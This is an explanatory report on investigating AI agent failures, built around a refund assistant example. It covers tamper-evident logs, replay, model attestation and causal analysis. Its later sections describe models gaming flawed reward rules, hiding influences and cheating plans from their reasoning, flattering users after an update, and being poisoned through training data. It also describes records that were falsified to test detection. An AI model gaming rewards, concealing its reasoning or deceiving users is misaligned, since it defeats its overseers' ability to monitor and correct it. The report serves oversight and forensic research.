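For the refund on day 47, the context window is the most valuable evidence because it contains the policy page the model read. If nobody logged it, the shop can still check the folder the assistant searches. But an employee who discovers the wrong refund will probably delete the old page immediately, which corrects the fault but destroys the best remaining evidence of it, so the shop should copy the folder first. If an attacker was involved, there may be nothing left to copy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that manipulated text may exist only before or during the agent's run.

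Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the records left by OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant agent that can send emails and run commands. They installed it on a virtual computer and compared copies of the disk made before and after each action. The session transcripts were the richest source, with conversations, reasoning and tool calls in one place. OpenClaw also kept old versions of its configuration. But it wrote its runtime logs to a temporary folder, which many computers empty when they restart, so an investigator who switches the machine off to protect the evidence could lose part of it.

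Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the party that suffers an incident often can't get the evidence that would best explain it. They imagine a financial firm whose AI adviser, built on another company's model, begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, the logs and the documents the adviser searched, and can show that the documents alone don't reproduce the behaviour. Only the model's provider can examine the training data, and it finds that someone planted misleading examples there. A regulator sees only the harmful advice, and by the time it investigates, the provider has updated the model.

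This pattern is strongest when the cause lies in the model's training. In the example of the old policy page, the decisive evidence is text that passed through the vendor's software, and the vendor could easily have saved it. The customer still can't see that text, and the shop can see it only if the vendor shares its logs.

### Making a record hard to alter

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own log, so the log belongs on a machine or account the agent can't write to. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) enforced this separation in one set of tests. The log had its own database accounts, and the agent's software could reach the network only through the program that logged its traffic.

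Hashing exposes changes that get past such barriers. A hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number. The same file always gives the same number, and even a tiny change almost certainly gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it, so changing one entry affects every later hash.

A toy version is small enough to work by hand. Add each entry to the previous hash, square the sum, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The first entry has no previous hash, so the calculation starts from 0. The log of the refund has three entries:

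| Entry | Original hash | Hash if someone changes 60 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Days since delivery: 47 | 75 | 75 |
| Limit on the policy page, in days: 60 | 86 | 64 |
| Euros paid: 84 | 91 | 79 |

The first hash, 75, is the remainder when 47² is divided by 97. The second, 86, is the remainder for (75 + 60)², and the third, 91, is the remainder for (86 + 84)². Suppose the vendor changes 60 to 30 to hide that its search tool returned the old page. Anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 64, but the log has 86. If the vendor also replaces the 86 with 64, the third hash comes out as 79 instead of 91.

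The vendor can then replace that too, making the whole chain consistent again. This forgery fails only if someone outside the vendor's control, such as the shop or a public timestamping service, has kept the original final hash of 91. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that when an operator runs a log entirely within its own systems, others still have to trust the operator.

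The toy function is too weak for real use. Changing 60 to 81, for example, still gives 86, so nobody would notice the change. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.

Operators can also sign entries with a secret key, which lets outsiders check who signed them. These measures need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report on a program that checks each tool call against a policy and writes a signed, chained record of it. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

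Once investigators copy the evidence, they need a chain of custody. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as documentation of who accessed a piece of evidence, when and for what purpose, from its collection to the courtroom. For example, the vendor's engineer copies the log at 10:05 on 4 March, records its hash and gives the copy to an auditor, who signs for it and recalculates the hash. If the hashes match, the auditor has the same file that the engineer copied. The documentation doesn't cover anything that happened to the log before 10:05.

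### What a perfect chain can leave out

A hash chain protects entries only after the software has written them. If the logging software had recorded a limit of 30 days when the page gave 60, the hashes would have been 75, 64 and 79 from the start, and every check would pass. If it had never recorded the policy page at all, the other two entries would form a valid chain ending in 61. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a system of this kind, excludes completeness from its goals because some events may never reach the recorder.

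*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented agent that emails documents in a setting like a law firm. Company policy requires a person to approve every outgoing attachment before it is sent. The agent's log is signed, its chain is intact, and it contains three emails with attachments. The company's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four. Without another record, nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log dropped an entry, or an employee used the agent's account.

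Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent could break a rule without changing any independent record, no sound procedure can confirm from the records that it always obeyed the rule. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because an action that was never recorded leaves them unchanged. Proving a violation can take much less evidence. If emails need approval, for example, it's enough to have one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

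But the list of approvals has to be complete. In another example, a storage migration destroyed an hour of the approval log. An auditor who finds no approval from that hour can't conclude that nobody gave one.

Their remedy is a second record, written by a component that the agent and its operators don't control. The bank already provides one for the shop's payments. The shop can compare the two lists to find payments missing from the assistant's log and logged payments that the bank never made. The bank has no record of which policy page the assistant read, so a second record of that would have to come from somewhere else, such as the search tool.

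### How complete are agent logs in practice?

Dai and colleagues audited 16 harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, calls its tools and normally writes the record. None of the 16 kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16. Human reviewers checked a sample of the study's other judgements, but not these.

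The researchers then ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks and separately recorded everything that passed between each harness and its model. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model requested several tools at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single request. It recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, and the remaining entries looked complete and orderly.

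Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records (9%) would have misled a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, so the 9% isn't an estimate for agents in general. The study also doesn't show how reliable records are over days of work, because its tasks lasted at most seven minutes each.

Dai and colleagues also made a harness falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but comparing the record with the separate ledger exposed every falsification.

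Careful reading was a poor substitute for the ledger for detecting altered records. The researchers made one change to a copy of each of 115 records and mixed the altered copies with the originals. One language model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The same models correctly identified the programming fault in 74% to 91% of runs, so a reader can draw the right conclusion from a record without knowing whether the record is accurate.

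Even a separate ledger can contain false information. In a further experiment, a program changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the ledger, so the ledger's record of the model's messages contained the same false results. A second part of the ledger, which logged how each process on the computer had ended, exposed all 11 changes.

### Objections to keeping everything

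A complete log of the refund assistant would contain customers' names, addresses and purchases, and would sometimes mention a death in the family. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that logging for accountability may become a form of surveillance. Replacing names with codes offers limited protection because attackers can sometimes recover the sensitive information, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

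The proposed remedies limit who can see the data, for what purpose and for how long. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of its entries by default and lets the operator reveal one event without the rest. An operator can also build the chain from hashes of the messages instead of the messages, then delete a message without breaking the chain. But the hash of a short entry, such as a delivery date, can reveal the entry, since anyone can calculate the hash of every date in a year and compare. Recorders can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the entry before hashing it.

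Zhao and colleagues suggest that a second record should contain only what is needed to check the rule. For the refund limit, this would be the order number, the delivery date, the amount and any approval. It needn't include why the customer returned the boots.

Retention periods create a more direct conflict. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, which *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (2025) defines as leaving no trace of user data after the interaction. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a thorough investigation impossible. They recommend strict conditions for zero-retention contracts, a default period of full logging for everyone else, and longer retention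 where mistakes could be serious, such as when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions.

They would also extend the default period when an investigation begins. That helps only if somebody notices the failure before the records are deleted, and silent failures can last longer than 30 days. If the shop's accountant finds the wrong refund during a quarterly review, the model developer may have deleted its copy weeks earlier. Under a zero-retention contract with the developer, the shop or the vendor can still keep its own record of everything it sent and received, but that record won't show what happened inside the developer's systems.

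Storage is a weaker objection when the records are text. If the record of each refund request takes 100 kilobytes, enough for about 15,000 words, 10,000 requests a day produce 365 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. In one set of Dai and colleagues' tests, the separate ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check, though they calculate that 1.08 times would have been enough.

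Companies also want to protect trade secrets, which may include system prompts, the agent's software and the model's weights. Ezell and colleagues propose redacted logs in incident reports and fuller ones for investigators who request them. In serious cases, investigators could examine the model on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. These limits protect the secrets but leave the public dependent on a few people with access, so Ezell and colleagues also suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular summaries. Not knowing what liability a detailed log might create also gives companies a reason not to keep one, at least where no law requires it.

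A sensible compromise is to keep a small record for years and the full transcript for a few months. With the small record, the shop could still prove years later that it paid a refund on day 47 without an employee's approval. But if it has deleted the retrieved page and the customer's message by then, it can no longer tell whether the assistant read the wrong policy or made an exception because of the customer's sad story.

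## Can a failure be reproduced, and can anyone show which model ran?

If the shop still has the full transcript of the refund on day 47, the vendor can give the assistant the same message again and see whether it makes the same mistake. Engineers call this replay. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so even if the assistant now refuses the refund, the transcript may still be accurate and the fault may still be there.

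### Why the same prompt gives different answers

The most obvious reason is sampling, the random element in how the software picks each fragment of text, or token. Operators can set the "temperature" to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token. They can also record the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, and use it again. In theory, either should make the output repeatable. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In the number format most programs use,

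(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

The effect of rounding such "floating-point" numbers is easier to see on a computer that keeps only three significant digits. Adding 1,230 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,230, because each addition gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230. Adding the two fours first gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the varying order of additions to batching. A shared server handles several users' requests together, and its software splits up the additions in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. Many engineers had thought the order varied because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at unpredictable times. But when the lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got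 exactly the same result each time.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers. If the batch contains one request, one part of the chip adds a and b while another adds c and d, and the chip then combines the two sums. If it contains four requests, a single part adds a, b, c and d from left to right. The refund decision can therefore depend on how many other people's requests the server was handling at that moment, which the shop's logs don't show.

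To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so the answers drift further apart. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also alter answers, especially when a model reasons at length before answering.

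An agent's surroundings change too. If an employee has deleted the old policy page, a replay finds only the new one and the assistant correctly refuses. The vendor can avoid this by giving the model the recorded search results instead of searching again. It also has to replace the payment system with a dummy, or a successful replay will send the customer another €84. The model's provider may also have updated the model without telling anyone.

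### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the small GPU programs, called kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but the server was slower. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 with an improved version.

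Within weeks, SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, had a deterministic mode built on this work, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Its rival vLLM also has one. But few operators use these modes for ordinary customers. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels can reduce the tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed a batch of 11 by 56%.

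Newer methods slow the model less. Zhao and colleagues pad every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while the model is generating, so that most of the fast standard kernels add numbers in the same order. This produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper about its own system, reports about 1.8% extra delay.

The deterministic modes don't yet work in every case. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the exact scores that a model gives to each possible next token when it generates an answer token by token and when it processes the same answer all at once. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave identical scores in all 384 comparisons. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the scores matched in only 5 or 192 of 384, depending on the kernels. Small differences in the scores often leave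 the text unchanged, but they matter to an investigator who checks a recorded answer by having the model process it all at once, which is much faster than generating it again.

Qin and colleagues built an engine called Vosti and proved by machine that batching and reusing earlier calculations can't change its scores, provided the model and the deployment stay the same. Vosti passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models, though it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. They point out that a deterministic system can still compute the wrong thing. For example, an assistant could make the same wrong refund every time.

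### How many replays are enough?

Suppose the assistant makes the wrong refund in a fraction p of runs under the recorded conditions. As with a clean run of tests, n independent replays all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which must be no more than 0.05 for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If p is 1%, n has to be at least

ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so the vendor needs 299 replays.

| How often the failure occurs | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that ten replays all miss it |
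|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 2 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 1 run in 10 | 29 | 35% |
| 1 run in 100 | 299 | 90% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 2,995 | 99% |

If a vendor tries the message ten times and gets ten refusals, its report that it "could not reproduce" the failure shows very little, because that result is compatible with any failure rate up to about 26%. Even at temperature 0, if the model continued to write "New York City" in 8 of every 1,000 answers, an investigator would need 373 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

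Exact replay aims to reproduce the recorded output token by token, using the same model, settings, seed and tool results. If a long answer matches completely, the investigator has good reason to believe the vendor has the right model and the record contains everything that affected the answer. A match on the single word "approved" is much weaker evidence, since many models would write it. A mismatch shows that something differs, but not whether it is the model, the settings or the rounding. Long agent runs are especially hard to match. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has a 98% chance of going as before, the whole run repeats only 67% of the time.

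In statistical reproduction, the vendor repeats the run many times and counts the failures to estimate how often they occur. If three of 299 replays produce the wrong refund, the assistant can fail this way and does so in roughly 1% of runs. This doesn't establish what happened on day 47, but it is the better way to check a repair. Once the vendor has reworded the instructions, the old seed no longer leads to the old answer, so one correct result with that seed may be luck. Investigators can also replay a run with one condition changed to test a suspected cause.

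Another possible explanation for the 299 clean replays is that the vendor is testing a different model from the one that made the refund.

### Signed version identifiers

Solberg points out in *Sable* (2026) that someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model gets back only text and can't tell which model produced it. A provider could save money by using a smaller model or by quantizing the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits. Attestation is evidence that a particular model and configuration produced a particular output.

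The simplest kind is a signed receipt:

1. The provider calculates a hash of the model's weights and publishes it under the model's name.
2. For each request, its software records that hash, the settings, the time, and hashes of the prompt and the answer.
3. The software signs the record with the provider's secret key, and the customer checks the signature with the matching public key.

A signed receipt adds only milliseconds of delay, as with Nian and colleagues' signed tool calls. But the customer has to trust the provider to have written the right hash. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A receipt is still useful after an incident, because a provider that later names a different model contradicts the receipt it signed.

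The hash must also belong to the file that runs. Developers often sign the original weights, while operators run a quantized copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proposes that independent parties repeat the quantization, compare hashes and publish the results in a public append-only log. This works only if every honest attempt produces exactly the same file. For one common file format, that requires recording details of how the software was built and a hash of a calibration file. Outsiders couldn't recompute the calibration file on the processors the researchers tested.

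### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's operator can't read or change. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The program then hashes the model's weights as it loads them and creates a signing key, which the processor confirms in a signed report. The program signs each answer with that key. The customer checks the chain of signatures back to the manufacturer and compares the hashes with the published ones.

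Customers have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks, instead of the provider's word. Song adds that the method ties the provider to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Physical attacks are a particular concern because the provider being checked may own the building that houses the chips. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts the keys behind such signatures by placing equipment costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory.

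Running a model in a chip's protected mode slows it only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that Nvidia's H100 GPUs produced 4% to 8% fewer tokens per second in this mode. On CPUs, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, the loss was under 10%.

### Recomputation by a second party

An auditor with a copy of the model can check an answer by running the model on the recorded prompt. If the software is deterministic, the results should match exactly. Otherwise the auditor has to decide how much difference rounding can explain.

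*DiFR* (2025) describes a test in which the provider and the auditor use the same seed, so most remaining differences come from rounding or a change to the model. With 300 tokens of output, the test could almost always distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the original. *IMMACULATE* (2026) tests a similar audit on substitutions such as replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one. In *VeriLLM* (2025), several verifiers each recompute a segment and compare the model's internal numbers statistically.

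Checking an answer takes up to one extra run, but an auditor can check a random sample instead of every answer. If the provider substitutes a cheaper model on 5% of requests and the test always detects it, checking 59 randomly chosen answers gives a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution.

The auditor needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, and everyone else has to trust the auditor. Song notes that customers of closed models never have all three. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a university or a competitor could do the audit.

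A customer can also check part of the calculation without having the whole model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers of a run, then reveals the numbers and weights along one path through the network so the customer can recompute that path. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12. The check can miss a small deviation elsewhere in the network.

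### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof covers the whole calculation, and the customer can check it without the weights or a GPU. That seems impossible at first, but a method for checking matrix multiplication, published by Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977, shows the principle. Suppose a provider claims that

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50),

where the semicolons separate rows. The checker picks a random pair of numbers, say 1 and 10. Multiplying the second matrix by this pair gives 65 and 87, and multiplying the first matrix by those gives 239 and 543. The claimed product times the original pair also gives 239 and 543, so it passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 553. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check needs about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than the usual way of calculating the product.

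The provider mustn't know the random numbers in advance, or it could invent a false product that passes. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate versions of the same idea:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, built from hashes.
2. It runs the model and commits to every intermediate number.
3. It hashes these commitments to obtain the random challenges, so it can't choose them to suit itself.
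4. It answers the challenges, and the answers form the proof.
5. The customer checks the proof against the prompt, the answer and the published commitment.

The customer has to trust the cryptography and the checking software, and needs a reliable way to link the commitment to a model. *NanoZK* (2026) includes a check of the commitment against the model identity the provider has announced.

These proofs used to be far too slow. In the March 2026 comparison in *Towards Verifiable AI*, zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg's system, Sable, proves a 4,096-token run of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents at public prices. It is 135 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. But repeated proofs gradually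 reveal the weights, so Sable suits only open-weight models for now.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a system that keeps the weights secret. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. One GPU proves about 110 tokens per second, and checking the 19-megabyte proof takes about 17 seconds. Generating the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with ordinary software. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and Solberg notes that by default it checks only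 one generated token per proof.

Both systems produce proofs for an integer version of the model, because rounding makes the ordinary calculation hard to specify exactly. Song considers this a fundamental weakness, since an honest provider running ordinary software may be unable to produce a proof. Test results support this objection. According to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched FlashProve's integer model at every token.

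Solberg proposes that the provider serve the integer version to customers. His version picks the same most probable token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. With 32 requests at once, the server ran at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version. Song instead checks random samples of the ordinary calculation and allows for rounding. But under his default settings, a provider that skips almost half of the work would still pass, and the main demonstration covers a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

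| Method | Whom or what the customer must trust | Measured cost | Model size in the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | The provider | About 8 milliseconds per signed tool call | Does not depend on size |
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker and the chip's physical security | 4–8% fewer tokens per second on GPUs | Up to 70 billion parameters, on ordinary processors |
| Recomputation | An auditor with the weights, prompt and seed | Up to one extra run per answer checked | Up to 70 billion |
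| Cryptographic proof | The cryptography and the checking software | 41–50 times the run (Solberg); 72–94 times the GPU time (FlashProve) | 32 billion; 400 billion |

### Which model ran, and whether it was right

A valid proof for the refund on day 47 would show that the committed model, given the customer's message and the old policy page, approved the payment. It wouldn't show that the approval was correct, because the old page is part of the input, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of anything outside tools return from what the proof covers. But it would rule out a swapped model, so the investigator could concentrate on the page, the instructions and the model itself.

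For this purpose, the provider could sign a receipt for each answer and produce a proof only when someone asks. If all 10,000 of the shop's daily requests were 4,096 tokens long, proving every answer at Solberg's price would cost $640 a day, while proving the answer in one disputed refund would cost 6.4 cents. The provider would have to serve the integer version from the start and keep the weights, the prompt and the seed.

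### When the provider has changed the model

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of the fraudulent financial advice, the regulator has only transcripts and reported version names for a model that the provider has since updated. It can query the new version or train a substitute to imitate the old one, but neither shows whether the original fault lay in the model or in what it had read. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose that the final report rate confidence in each finding separately: high for the provider's finding about its own training data, medium for the firm's reconstruction from its logs, and low for the regulator's observations.

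They propose closing part of this gap with model-version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, configuration, searched documents and serving conditions that produced it. In the refund case, that link would have to cover the policy folder as well as the weights. This is still a research proposal, and no common standard requires providers to disclose such evidence. With attestation, the regulator in the example could at least have established that it was questioning a different model from the one that gave the advice.

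Attestation identifies a model but doesn't preserve it. A model with 400 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, so storage is not the main obstacle. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But an outsider would still need permission to run them, and perhaps the old chips and software too, because Zhao and colleagues' guarantee holds only if both stay the same. An integer version avoids this problem, since whole numbers have the same sum in any order. An investigator running ordinary weights on new machines may have to settle for statistical reproduction. If the provider has deleted the weights, an attestation can still establish which model approved the refund, but nobody can measure how often it would have made the same mistake.

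## Can investigators find out why it happened?

Suppose the vendor has the full transcript of the refund on day 47 and has replayed it on the right model. The vendor still doesn't know whether the assistant paid because of the old policy page. For an investigator, a factor is a cause of a failure if the failure would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without it. A transcript can't show that, so the investigator needs other evidence.

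### Several causes at once

A failure usually has many causes in this sense. Ezell and colleagues sort them into three groups, drawing on methods that aviation investigators use for human error. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training data, standing instructions and surrounding software. Contextual factors vary with the occasion and include the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term refers to observable behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent has anything like a human mind.

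The refund may have had one cause of each kind. The vendor's search tool ignores the age of documents, somebody left the old page in the folder, and the assistant mistook that page for a current one. Removing any one of these causes might have prevented the payment, and each would need a different repair. The third, a cognitive error, is the hardest to establish. Of the seven types of activity record that Ezell and colleagues list, only the recorded reasoning, the outputs and data such as timestamps help to identify such errors.

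A failure in April 2025 shows how hard it can be to separate system factors. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated account. The update had combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

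Two changes to a model can together cause a failure that neither causes alone. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are flattering with neither change, 5% with either one alone, and 30% with both. Testing each change separately would reveal no problem. After the failure, undoing either change would bring the rate back to 5%, so both are causes and it makes no sense to ask which one was the real cause. Testing every combination of three changes requires training eight versions of the model, and testing every combination of ten requires training 1,024.

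OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The company therefore had much better evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem than that any particular change did. It could restore the old version without knowing which change was responsible, but it would need to know before using the same ratings in the next version.

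### Changing one thing and running it again

The most common way to explain an agent's failure is to have a person or a language model read the transcript and name the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a reader can't tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They analysed a collection of tests in which harmful instructions reached agents by different routes. Among the successful attacks, 84.9% had arrived in the response of an online service rather than in a local file. This doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the test tasks used that route. After adjusting for the type of attack, the researchers couldn't find a difference between the routes.

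Controlled replay avoids this problem by changing only the suspected cause. Suppose the vendor replays the day-47 request 100 times with the old page and 100 times without it, and the assistant makes the wrong refund 40 times with the page and twice without. The page raises the failure rate by 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28 to 48. If the replays match the conditions of that day, the vendor can also estimate whether the page caused the original refund. About 2 runs in 100 fail without the page, so at most about 2 of the 40 failures would have happened anyway. The probability that the original refund depended on the page is therefore at least about 38/40, or 95%.

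The vendor still doesn't know why the model followed the page. It may have trusted the shop's search tool, missed the date at the top, or preferred the limit that favoured the customer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four ways to alter what an agent sees, and further replays can use them to narrow down the explanation:

| Alteration | In the refund case | What the vendor can learn |
|---|---|---|
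| Repair the error | Change 60 days to 30 on the old page | Whether the wrong number matters, or something else on the page |
| Substitute harmless text of the same length | Replace the page with one about gift wrapping | Whether a long text alone distracts the model |
| Change the apparent source | Present the same text as the customer's claim | Whether the model follows it because it came from the shop |
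| Insert an error | Add the old page to a request that went well | Whether the page causes failures elsewhere |

Whether a model corrects a wrong claim can depend heavily on where the claim appears to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own earlier reasoning and attributed them, word for word, to a user, a tool or a memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

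Editing the transcript doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the assistant has paid the customer, deleting the payment from its history leaves the money in the customer's account. The replay then tests a situation that could never have arisen. To measure the full effect of an early mistake, the vendor has to restart from a point before the mistake.

The restart can also go wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated agent environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but in 9 of the 24 states they behaved differently from the original run. This rose to 20 states when the tools failed more often. The saved state had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed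 the problem, so investigators also need to compare a restored run with the original. The final result happened to be the same in every case. Because the experiment used a fixed script instead of a model, it doesn't show how much such differences would affect a real agent.

When two steps matter only in combination, changing one at a time can misrepresent their importance. Jaineet Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a step's contribution over every order in which someone could correct the steps. If correcting either of two steps would prevent a failure, each gets half the responsibility. Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases whose causes were known in advance.

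### What the model wrote while reasoning

The text a model writes before its answer may leave out what influenced the answer. So even if the assistant's recorded reasoning on day 47 includes "the policy allows 60 days, so this is fine", that may not fully explain what the assistant did.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' explanations leave out something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They then selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, since the switch was good evidence that the hint had made the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.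 Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In a second experiment, they trained models in six environments with a flawed scoring rule. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

For an investigator, a mention is therefore much better evidence than silence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the customer's sad story influenced the refund, and that the model would mention the story 25% of the time if it did and never if it didn't. If the reasoning doesn't mention the story, the probability that it influenced the refund falls only to 43%.

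Later studies had more varied results. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR repeated the hint experiment with more complicated hints. When a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, those steps nearly always appeared in its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models ordinary questions without hints, such as whether one place is further south than another, and then asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible justification each time. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. So recorded reasoning is probably more useful for finding out how an agent planned a long break-in than which of two policy pages led to a simple refund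 decision.

Training can also reduce the value of this evidence. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that planned in its reasoning to cheat on a programming test by skipping part of it. When researchers strongly penalised such thoughts during training, models could learn to hide them and still misbehave. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability, or how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Investigators therefore can't assume that reliability figures for an older model hold for its successor.

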